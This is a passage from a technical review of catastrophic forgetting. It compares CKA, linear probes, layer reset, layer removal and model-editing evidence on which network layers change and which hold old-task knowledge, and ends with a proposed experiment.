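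Neither result would show by itself that the late layers held the old task. Showing that would require a test of old-task performance, such as layer reset. Billa measured changes in activity and did not test whether the models had forgotten anything.

### How far the results reach

The evidence on block design comes from five transformers, only two of them with parallel blocks, and the models also differ in training data and vocabulary. Billa says that a causal claim would need models that differ in block design alone. The control did not cover Mamba or RWKV because it groups parameters by transformer layer, so nobody knows whether their steep slopes would remain under it. All the runs used the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, and the control was applied to the larger models on only one objective.

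Moving every layer by the same fraction of its weights is also only one way to treat layers equally, since a 0.1% change may have little effect in one layer and a large effect in another. Billa suggests weighting each parameter by its effect on the output, though this would take much more computation. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), which studies training in general, suggests that balanced updates work better than unbalanced ones, but that exactly equal rates are unlikely to be best in every setting.

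The objectives don't include instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Other studies found the late rise in both, but they didn't equalize update sizes across layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the weight updates doubled in size from the early layers to the last, so the late rise there could still come from unequal updates.

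*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to track individual features of a model's activity across 13 saved stages of reinforcement learning. The largest change in any feature's average activity rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on sentiment, question answering and translation, and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The late rise therefore also appears with objectives other than Billa's, but we don't know how much of it would remain in these cases if every layer got updates of equal size.

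## How much of the old task can still be read at each depth?

A linear probe can test whether a layer still holds the information needed for the old task, which can't be determined from how far the layer's activity moved. A probe on a late layer should do badly on old photographs if training on the new task erased that information, and almost as well as before if the information survives in a rearranged form. Two studies ran versions of this test on the two halves of CIFAR-10, and both recovered far more of the old task than the fall in CKA would suggest.

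### Reading every layer at once

After their networks had forgotten the old task, Ramasesh and colleagues fed them the old photographs again, collected the activations from all the layers, and trained a single linear model to name the old classes. Accuracy on the old task, in per cent, was:

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, before the new task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Network, after the new task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
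| Linear model on all activations, after the new task | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Linear model on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The linear model recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in DenseNet, 93% in ResNet and 96% in VGG.

The last row shows untrained networks as a control. A network has far more activations than a small photograph has pixels, and spreading data over more dimensions can make classes easier to separate even if the network has learned nothing. The untrained networks did much worse than the trained ones, so the recovery depends on training. But they still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, and the linear model on the untrained VGG came within five points of the trained VGG's score with its old head after forgetting.

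The loss may be somewhat larger than the table shows. The first row gives the accuracy of the network's own head, which uses only the last representation, while the linear model uses every layer. A linear model trained on all the activations before the new task might have been more accurate than the head, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy.

Ramasesh and colleagues fit a linear model to the activity of the network's layers to see which layers it relied on for the old task. Before the network learned the new task, the linear model put most of its weight on the final layers. Afterward, it relied more on earlier ones. This fits their other evidence that the late layers are disrupted most, although the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the activity it multiplies.

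### Reading one depth at a time

A model that reads every layer can't show how much of the old task remains at a given depth. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* gives separate figures from its rerun of the CIFAR-10 experiment, with a new probe fitted at each measuring point before the new task and again after it. The table shows probe accuracy on the old task, in per cent, beside the original CKA scores:

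| Measuring point | ResNet probe | Change | ResNet CKA | VGG probe | Change | VGG CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.5 → 64.6 | +1.1 | 0.97 | 67.9 → 66.9 | −1.1 | 0.95 |
| Second | 68.2 → 69.5 | +1.3 | 0.93 | 73.6 → 72.5 | −1.1 | 0.93 |
| Third | 71.6 → 71.3 | −0.3 | 0.88 | 78.6 → 75.7 | −2.9 | 0.85 |
| Fourth | 77.6 → 76.5 | −1.1 | 0.78 | 81.5 → 75.5 | −6.1 | 0.66 |
| Fifth | 80.1 → 79.0 | −1.1 | 0.31 | | | |
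| Sixth | 85.8 → 80.1 | −5.7 | 0.22 | | | |

The CKA scores come from Ramasesh and colleagues' own networks, so the two kinds of measurement describe the same designs but different training runs.

The ResNet's own accuracy on the old task fell from about 85% to just under 64%. The probe on its last representation lost only 5.7 points, about a quarter as much. Most of the forgetting therefore happened because the old head no longer matched the representation it received.

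Both studies found the greatest loss near the output, but they disagree about its size. Ramasesh and colleagues described the old task's subspace as erased from the late layers, whereas a probe on the ResNet's last layer could still classify four out of five old photographs correctly. Their own linear model is consistent with the probe result, so the disagreement comes mostly from the different measures used.

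The studies also differ about the early layers. Ramasesh and colleagues' CKA scores imply a small change there. *Probing Representation Forgetting* concludes that the lower layers forget nothing, and in the ResNet the first two probes improved. But the VGG's first two probes each lost about a point. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of a point in either direction could be noise.

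Before training on the new task, the ResNet's last stage raised probe accuracy on the old task from 80.1% to 85.8%. Afterwards, it raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 80.1%. The VGG's fourth stage had added three points before the new task, but it added none afterwards. Training on the new task removed most of what the late layers had added for the old task and kept nearly everything the earlier layers provided, which may be why Ramasesh and colleagues' linear model shifted its weight towards the input.

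*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* found a similar profile in an 18-layer ResNet whose accuracy on its first task had fallen to zero. During later training, probe accuracy on that task rose from 64.5% to 66.7% in the first of the network's four blocks and from 64.0% to 66.3% in the second, barely changed in the third (60.5% to 60.3%), and fell from 61.6% to 46.8% in the last. The paper claims that later training refined the early layers, but the gain was only about two percentage points. Comparing the final probe accuracy with the network's original output accuracy of 54.8% would suggest a gain of about twelve points, but the early probes had already exceeded that output before any later task began.

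### Longer sequences lose more

Training on only two tasks is a mild test of forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting* also divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained an 18-layer ResNet on them in order. The network's accuracy on the first task was 82.2% just after learning it and 20.8% after all ten tasks. A probe on the final network scored 64.8% on the first task. If a probe would initially have matched the network's own accuracy, probe accuracy on the last representation fell by about 17 points, three times the loss after one new task on CIFAR-10.

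Making this network four times as wide hardly changed its own accuracy after ten tasks (21.2%), but raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5%. A network with 101 layers scored 19.8% by itself and 67.9% with a probe. Ramasesh and colleagues found that wider networks forget about as much as narrower ones, but they measured forgetting at the output. Extra width seems to protect the representation even when the old head does no better.

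### Why CKA and probes disagree

As with the four photographs, the same CKA score in the trained networks can go with different effects on the old task. At the second measuring point, both networks scored 0.93, but the ResNet's probe gained 1.3 points while the VGG's lost 1.1. CKA and the probes also rank layers differently when the changes are larger. At the VGG's fourth stage, CKA was still 0.66 but the probe lost 6.1 points, while at the ResNet's fifth measuring point, CKA fell to 0.31 but the probe lost only 1.1 points.

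One reason is that CKA gives the most weight to the largest activations. In the earlier layer with two neurons, two cats produce (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two deer produce (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose new-task training moves only the first cat, from (1, 1) to (1, 10). A head that reads the first neuron still separates cats from deer without mistakes, but CKA falls to 0.56 because one large value now dominates the similarities between the photographs.

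CKA can also stay high when a layer loses the information a task needs. Suppose the first neuron responds strongly to lighting, with values of 10 and −10, and the second responds weakly to the animal, with 1 for a cat and −1 for a deer. If training sets the second neuron's output to zero, the layer no longer distinguishes cats from deer, and a probe does no better than guessing. CKA is still 0.99995, because almost all the variation in the layer's activity came from lighting. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that CKA can be high when features differ and low when they are related. It followed individual features through 120 epochs of training and found that CKA captured the overall trend but not the varied ways in which those features changed.

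CKA also ignores changes that matter a great deal to a fixed head. Wu's experiment with seven languages gives a real case. After the last language, these were the changes in the activity that entered the frozen head on mathematics problems:

| Trained part | Size of change | CKA with original | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 26% | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| Merged LoRA | 64% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
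| Shared LoRA | 97% | 0.37 | −0.10 |

The two measures disagreed about which method changed the activity most: shared LoRA by size, and merged LoRA by CKA. They did agree on programming problems. There is reason to be cautious about both measures, because the loss on the mathematics answers, shown in the last column, fell most where the activity had moved furthest.

Wu also derives that, with a frozen head, the right answer's lead over a rival changes by the dot product of the change in activity and the head's weights for the right answer minus its weights for the rival. Suppose the head scores "cat" by the first neuron and "deer" by the second, so the difference in weights is (1, −1). A cat with activity (3, 1) has a lead of 2. If its activity changes by (4, 4), which is 179% of the original activity's size, the lead is still 2. If it changes by (−1, 1.5), only 57% of the original size,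 the lead becomes −0.5 and the head outputs "deer".

### How high CKA gets without any shared memory

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data, suggests that a score of 0.9 in an early layer is not strong evidence that the layer kept what it had learned. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then trained others from the start without one of the ten classes. They used the retrained networks as the standard for real forgetting, and compared them with the original network and with networks treated with seven published methods for removing the class.

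At the first three of four measuring points, the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, although the original had learned the class and the retrained one had never seen it. Most of the unlearned networks scored about the same at these depths, except those from two methods that damaged the whole network. A high score in the early layers is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has kept a particular class. (All the CIFAR-10 networks began from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably raised the scores.) Kornblith and colleagues had already found that separately trained networks become more alike as they get wider, and that the early layers reach high similarity first.

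In the last representation, the scores varied much more. On photographs of the removed class, retrained networks that differed only in their random seeds averaged a CKA of 0.80 with each other, while the original network averaged 0.58 with them. So chance differences in training can lower CKA by 0.2 even when the networks have learned the same things. The 0.22 in Ramasesh and colleagues' ResNet is far below 0.80, so its late layers did change substantially, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the old task the change removed.

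Probes and CKA also ranked the unlearning methods differently. After SCRUB, a probe recognised 46% of the removed class, close to the 45% in a retrained network, but CKA with the retrained networks was only 0.52. After POUR-P, CKA was higher, at 0.63, but the probe recognised 83% of the removed class.

### Late activity that changes while the old task stays intact

The clearest evidence that late layers can change without forgetting comes from networks whose performance on old tasks does not drop. In neuroscience, representational drift is a gradual change in brain activity while behaviour stays stable. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to artificial networks in *Learning continually with representational drift*, where they define drift as a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on it. They argue that it can occur only with learning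 methods that leave the parameters free to change.

Si and Qin (2026) tested this in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* with an 18-layer ResNet that learned 100 ImageNet classes in 20 tasks of five. After every task, they ran the same photographs from the first task through the network and compared the activity with that from earlier stages of training. They trained ten networks for each method, and replaced batch normalisation because its running averages can shift with each new task and look like drift.

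With replay of 300 stored photographs per class, the networks kept their accuracy on the first task, but their activity on that task's photographs moved further from its original state with every new task, and it moved faster in the later stages than in the early ones. With a strong EWC penalty, the activity hardly moved, but the networks learned later tasks poorly.

Si and Qin then added to replay a penalty that kept the last two stages' activity on the first task's photographs near its original values. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. In these networks, the late change evidently didn't harm the old task. That doesn't prove that drift itself helps learning. Si and Qin point out that the penalty also alters the optimisation problem, and that a different way of holding the activity still might reduce accuracy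 on new tasks by less.

Replay matters to this result because it keeps training the output layer on old photographs, so that layer can adjust as the features change. In plain sequential training, nothing adjusts an old task's output layer to match the changed features. The same amount of change in the late layers can therefore be harmless in one network and cause severe forgetting in another.

The geometry of the activity was steadier than the activity itself. In stages 2 to 4, CKA between one task and the next was 0.87 to 0.97, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, with the deeper stages less stable. Stage 1 was an exception, with a CKA of only about 0.64 from one task to the next and wide variation between networks, although its activity on individual photographs drifted more slowly than that of the later stages. Si and Qin don't identify a cause, but their version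 of CKA first scales each photograph's activity to the same length, which may contribute to the gap between their 0.64 and the 0.97 in Ramasesh and colleagues' ResNet. Whether early layers are the most stable can therefore depend on the measure.

### What a probe's score leaves out

Probes are an imperfect measure because, as Hess and colleagues pointed out, they can use general features to do well on a task the network has never learned. They also train on old-task data, which for half of CIFAR-10 means up to 25,000 labelled photographs.

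A probe recognised 45% of a class that Yong and colleagues' retrained networks had never seen, which shows how large this effect can be. *Probing Representation Forgetting* reports a result that is equally hard to interpret, from a version of the ten-task experiment in which the data arrived as a stream. The ResNet scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it and 12.2% after all ten, but a probe on the final network scored 39.8%. A probe trained just after the first task might also have scored above 18.6%, but the network is very unlikely to have preserved an ability it never showed. Much of the 39.8% probably came from the probe's own training and from features the network learned in later tasks.

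The CIFAR-10 probes have no baseline from a network that never trained on the old classes, but Ramasesh and colleagues' freezing experiment gives a rough one. They froze every stage of their ResNet after training it on one half of CIFAR-10, and a new head could still classify the other half with an accuracy of very roughly 70% or more. If a probe would score 70% on the old classes in a network that had never trained on them, then training on the old task added about 16 points to reach 85.8%, and the new task removed 5.7 of them. That would be about a third of the gain, a more serious loss than a fall from 86% to 80% suggests. This estimate combines two sets of networks and two sets of classes, so it only indicates the scale of the loss.

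*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design. The models had learned text generated by a set of rules, and the researchers then deleted some of those rules. They fitted a probe at every depth using only examples that follow the remaining rules, and tested it on examples that use the deleted ones. The probe can't learn the deleted rules from its training data, so it scores well only if the model still represents them in the same way as the others. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information may survive in a different form. For example, in Filus and colleagues' image networks, a linear map from the new activity to the old restored most of the accuracy a probe had lost on the first task. The accuracy it didn't restore suggests that some information was lost.

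A network may also not use information that a probe can read. Yong and colleagues tested this by retraining unlearned networks on five photographs of the removed class and counting the epochs until they recognised at least 90% of new photographs of that class. Networks that had never seen the class either took 44 to 48 epochs or did not reach 90%. After the unlearning method SSD, which left the class 70% readable to a probe, networks took 25 to 35 epochs. After Amnesiac, which left it 75% readable, none of the three networks reached 90% within the time allowed.

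## Does the place of greatest change show where a task is stored?

When training on a new task changes a network's late layers most, it is tempting to conclude that those layers had stored the old task. That conclusion joins four claims, and researchers test each of them differently:

| Claim about a layer | How researchers test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It changed most | Compare its activity before and after new-task training | Whether its own weights caused the change, and whether the change did harm |
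| The network had to change it to learn the new task | Freeze it and measure new-task accuracy | Whether it changes when it is free to |
| Its old values restore the old task | Reset it and measure old-task accuracy | Whether other repairs would work as well |
| It holds the old task | Probe, remove or replace it, and compare with a network that never learned the task | How much the other layers contribute |

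In the earlier chain with weights of 2 and 3, doubling either weight moves the answer from 6 to 12. Suppose training doubles the late weight. That weight changed most, and resetting it restores the old answer, but doubling the early weight would also have produced 12. Halving the early weight now would also restore the old answer, even though training never changed that weight. Both weights produced the old answer, so it makes little sense to say that only one of them stored it.

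### Layers that change without mattering much

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained image networks on a single task, reset one layer to its random starting weights, and tested the network without retraining it. They called the layer ambient if accuracy barely fell and critical if accuracy collapsed.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. Resetting any other layer to its starting weights had little effect, so the network did not need the changes training had made there. But giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the later layers had evidently learned to work with the particular random weights they began with.

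Zhang and colleagues found that how far a layer's weights moved was a poor guide to whether the network needed the change. In the digit network, they saw no obvious link between the two. In a 16-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the late layers were mostly ambient and their weights moved less on average, but the largest changes to individual weights were still big. A 50-layer ResNet showed a weak link, which became less clear when they trained it with weight decay and batch normalisation. The critical layers of the ResNets were spread through the network, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small network of its own.

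Resetting one layer at a time can make a group of layers look less important than it is. In a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers, resetting any single layer above the first did little harm, but resetting all of them together did serious damage. Resetting every other layer did not, so the network could do without what about half of its layers had learned.

These networks learned only one task, so the test shows which learned changes that task needed but gives no information about an older task. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in language models by deleting whole layers, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They measured the angle between the activity entering a block of layers and the activity leaving it, and removed the block with the smallest angle, which was usually in the later part of the model. They then "healed"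 the model with a little LoRA training on general web text, so that the layers on either side of the gap could adjust to each other.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four answers per question, accuracy stayed roughly flat as they removed more layers, then fell sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Simply deleting the deepest layers except the last worked nearly as well after healing, but quickly ruined the models without healing.

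So a model can lose many of the layers that fine-tuning usually changes most and still answer factual questions. The last layer was an exception. It transformed the activity far more than the layers just below it, and Gromov and colleagues advise against removing it. Billa also found a large part of the total change in this layer in most models. The change in the final layer may therefore mean something different from the change a few layers earlier.

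The deeper layers do contribute to some tasks. Llama-2-70B got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning as soon as any layers were removed, and its loss on next-word prediction rose steadily with the number removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers matter most for storing knowledge and late ones for more complicated computation. The result for factual questions does not establish that early layers matter most for storing knowledge, because knowledge spread over many layers could also survive the loss of some of them, a possibility the researchers do not rule out.

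The layers a task depends on can also stay the same when training changes the weights. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Mathematics accuracy fell by 60% to 80% when they did this to layer 23 in Qwen or to certain middle layers, chiefly 15 and 18, in Llama. The same layers were critical in versions of each model that had gone through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or training on another model's answers. On factual questions, no single layer was critical, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%. Other studies of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning found the largest changes in activity near the output, so the layers that change most under such training need not be the ones a skill depends on most.

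### Can information move from one layer to another?

If training moves information between layers, a layer could change a great deal without the network losing anything. Two studies of fine-tuning suggest that something like this happens, with information from the later layers appearing in earlier ones.

*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared the invariances of layers, meaning the changes to a photograph that barely affect a layer's activity. The researchers altered photographs in ways that barely affected one layer of a pretrained model, then used CKA to check whether a layer of the fine-tuned model also responded to the altered photographs as it had to the originals. A score near 1 means that both layers are insensitive to the same changes.

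Merlin and colleagues took a 12-layer model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The invariances of pretrained layers 6 to 12 matched those of fine-tuned layers 4 to 8 better than those of the fine-tuned layers at the same depth. The researchers call this compression and suggest that it frees the later layers to learn what the new task needs.

The effect was small, with a largest gain of 0.06 on a scale that runs to 1. The comparison also leaves out how well the pretrained layers already matched each other. If pretrained layer 6 already shared most of layer 9's invariances, fine-tuning may have changed only layer 9 and moved nothing into layer 6.

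The same measurements complicate the claim that late layers change most, because the first two layers changed their invariances about as much as the last ones, even though these early layers' CKA with the pretrained model stayed close to 1. Merlin and colleagues think early layers may need to adapt to a new kind of picture, as in Lee and colleagues' results with corrupted photographs.

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models of the same size, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They used linear probes to measure how much grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, each layer still held. BERT kept this information up to about layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began to decline around layer 5, and in the upper layers probe accuracy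 fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

Durrani and colleagues also ranked individual neurons by how much the probe relied on them. After fine-tuning, more of the top-ranked neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet were in the lower layers, a shift they describe as relocation. But erasure in the upper layers alone would produce the same shift, because neurons there would fall in the ranking and lower-layer neurons would take their place. No layer of either fine-tuned model reached the original model's probe accuracy, although the shortfall was under 2%, so there is little sign that the lower layers gained anything.

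Removing layers gave a similar picture. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was, in per cent:

| Model | All layers | Top six removed | Bottom six removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.0 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 84.4 | 61.6 |
| XLNet | 86.0 | 83.5 | 68.1 |

The top half was largely dispensable in all three models. In RoBERTa and XLNet, removing the bottom half caused larger losses, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to the grammatical knowledge concentrated there. The losses may also occur because the upper layers then receive activity unlike any they have seen before, which Gromov and colleagues also expect when they remove early layers.

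Finer measurements show more movement than measurements of whole layers. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and tracked their circuits, the connections between a model's components that most affect its answers on a task. They measured how far a circuit shifted by adding up the changes in every connection's effect. Circuits shifted substantially even for tasks the model already performed perfectly, and the attention components shifted much more than the feed-forward ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training is outdated as a guide to which parameters to train.

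That seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues, and also *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which located facts in Llama-3.1-8B by copying activity between true and false statements and found nearly identical locations before and after instruction tuning. The results can both be right because a layer's connections can change while its total effect stays the same. Suppose two connections in one layer have effects of 0.8 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.3 and 0.6. The circuit distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, but the layer's total effect is still 0.9. The tasks also differ, and Chen and colleagues found that circuits for factual knowledge, which they associate with feed-forward components, changed less than circuits for skills.

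### Facts that one layer carries and another can change

Studies of model editing offer the clearest evidence that finding where a model stores something is different from finding where it can be changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly.

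To locate a fact they used causal tracing. They add random noise to the words for the landmark, so that the model no longer gives the right city. Then they copy the activity from a clean run into the noisy run at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

In one example, the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and adding the noise lowers this to 0.001. If copying a layer's activity raised it to 0.462, that layer's effect would be 0.5, because half of the lost probability would be restored.

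To edit a fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Editing success had little relation to the tracing effect, although one would expect editing to work best where tracing finds the fact. The correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%. On average, ROME made more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last.

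Hase and colleagues then tried to make editing more like tracing, for example by erasing facts or by making the model give the right answer from noisy input. The tracing effect still added at most about three percentage points. They explain that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing measures where the model carries a fact as it computes an answer, whereas editing measures where changing the weights can override that fact. Hase and colleagues argue that researchers should not use success at one to confirm conclusions about the other.

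*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, though later layers would respond if it changed. The layer's activity is therefore (1, 0) on the first prompt and (−1, 0) on the second. If we copy the first prompt's activity into the second along only the diagonal direction (1, 1), the second becomes (0, 1). This switches on a neuron that the model was not using to tell the prompts apart, and the output changes as if the layer had carried the answer. The paper shows that edits like ROME's are roughly equivalent to interventions of this kind.

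*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that even a very good edit is weak evidence of where a behavior is stored. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (separate attention units) in the model Alpaca-7B, and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the activity of those heads. The same edit on 16 random heads often did nothing. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for a given set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training that could change every layer. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five worked equally well, though none of the five had stood out in the probing.

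Layer reset also edits only a few layers, so the same objection partly applies. Resetting the late stages restored old-task accuracy in Ramasesh and colleagues' networks, but a different change to some other layer might have as well. A reset is a much more restricted edit, though, because it restores values that the old task itself produced, whereas Wang and Veitch could search for whatever values worked best. This makes it better evidence that the changes in those layers caused the forgetting, but not that those layers alone had held the task.

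Copying activity from one model into another has a similar weakness as a test of where a fact is stored. If the receiving model already knows the fact, its later layers may supply it even if the copied activity doesn't contain it. *TULIP* (2026), a study of making models unlearn facts, therefore copied activity into a model that had never learned the fact. When the activity was copied in beyond a certain depth, that model could produce the right answer just as well. The layers beyond that depth were reading out an answer that earlier layers had already formed, and the depth varied widely from one word to the next.

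### Training the early layers and freezing the late ones

If the late layers hold most of what a model has learned, freezing them should protect that knowledge. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* with a method they call LayerTracer. They applied the model's output head to the activity at every layer to see where its eventual answer emerged, and found that most of the change came in the deep layers. They also blanked out the context words at one layer at a time. The effect on the answer changed most sharply from layer to layer in the early layers, which they took as a sign that those layers were better suited to training. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and short prompts built from pairs of opposites such as "hot" and "cold".

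They then trained only the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 262 billion tokens of Chinese web text, with the early half frozen, the late half frozen or nothing frozen. Accuracy on two multiple-choice tests in Chinese was, in per cent, with answers read either from the text the model wrote or from the probabilities it gave each option:

| Trained part | C-Eval, written | C-Eval, probabilities | CMMLU, written | CMMLU, probabilities |
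|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early half | 29.40 | 29.55 | 28.25 | 28.42 |
| Whole model | 26.62 | 26.32 | 25.11 | 25.27 |
| Late half | 25.39 | 25.55 | 25.17 | 25.61 |

Training the early half gave the best score every time. Training the whole model gave a higher score than training the late half on C-Eval, but a slightly lower one on CMMLU. All the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the two weaker models had barely any measurable ability on these tests. Wu and colleagues report no variation over five repeats, but they repeated only the evaluation, and a fixed model gives the same answers each time. Even the examples of good output from the best model include the statement that New York is the capital of the United States.

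The paper doesn't report Qwen3-0.6B's score before the extra training, so we can't tell whether training the early half preserved the model's knowledge, added to it, or only damaged it less than the alternatives did.

The result seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who kept far more of the old answers by freezing the bottom layers. But the experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter. Zheng and colleagues' new task had the same form as the old one, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on ordinary text, which gives a model much more to learn than a different set of answers. Zheng and colleagues also stopped training once the model had mastered the new task, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on the whole collection. Finally, Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy only on the old task, while the Chinese tests cover knowledge the model could have acquired before or during the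 new training.

The kind of data is the most plausible explanation, because freezing the bottom blocks also failed to help in *A Deafening Silence*, where the new data were Korean text. Researchers could test this by freezing each end of one model during both kinds of training and reporting separately how much it retained and how much it learned.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

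Most studies measure change, importance or readability, but not all three in the same networks. Measuring them together would require three copies of the same starting network. The first copy learns only the old task, the second learns the old task and then the new one, and the third learns only the new one. Starting from the same network makes it easier to swap layers between the copies.

Researchers would first run the layers of the first two copies on each other's inputs to separate each layer's own change from the change it inherits from earlier layers. They would do this after training with ordinary steps and again after training with equal steps.

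To measure how much the old task depends on different layers, researchers would reset groups of layers at both ends of the network, each with the same number of weights, and measure old-task accuracy. They would reset groups because Zhang and colleagues found that a network may tolerate resetting any one layer but not several. In separate runs, they would freeze each group in turn while training on the new task, to find which layers must change for the network to learn it.

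A fresh probe at each depth would measure how accurately the old task can be read from each of the three copies. The third copy gives a baseline, because its features owe nothing to the old task. A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use, so the probes would need a second test. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) provides a suitable one. It takes a model that knows certain facts and replaces the activity in one layer with that of a model that never learned them. The fall in the log-probability of the right answer measures how much that layer's activity contributes. Repeating this with activity from a model that has supposedly forgotten the facts gives a second fall, and dividing the second by the first gives the share erased at that depth. If the first fall were 4 and the second 1, the model that was meant to forget would have lost a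 quarter of what the layer carried.

In sequential training, this measure would count rearranged activity as erased because later layers could not use it, even though a probe would still read it. The difference between the two results would show how much information about the old task was still present but unusable.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes restoring activity and weights separately, layer by layer, in two models with 7 billion parameters, so the method is practical at that scale. Most of the extra work would be training the third copy and the frozen versions.

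The competing accounts predict different results. If late layers hold information specific to the old task, their own change should be largest, resetting them should restore the most accuracy, and the probes should lose most of what the old task had added there. If late layers change most mainly because of their position, each layer's own change should be similar at every depth, and resetting the early layers should help more. If what the network learned for the old task survives but no longer matches the head, late activity should change a lot, the probes should lose little, and copying in the new activity should still greatly reduce accuracy. If the location depends on the task, changing the new task from unfamiliar classes to noisy pictures of the old ones should move both the largest own change and the most useful reset towards the input.
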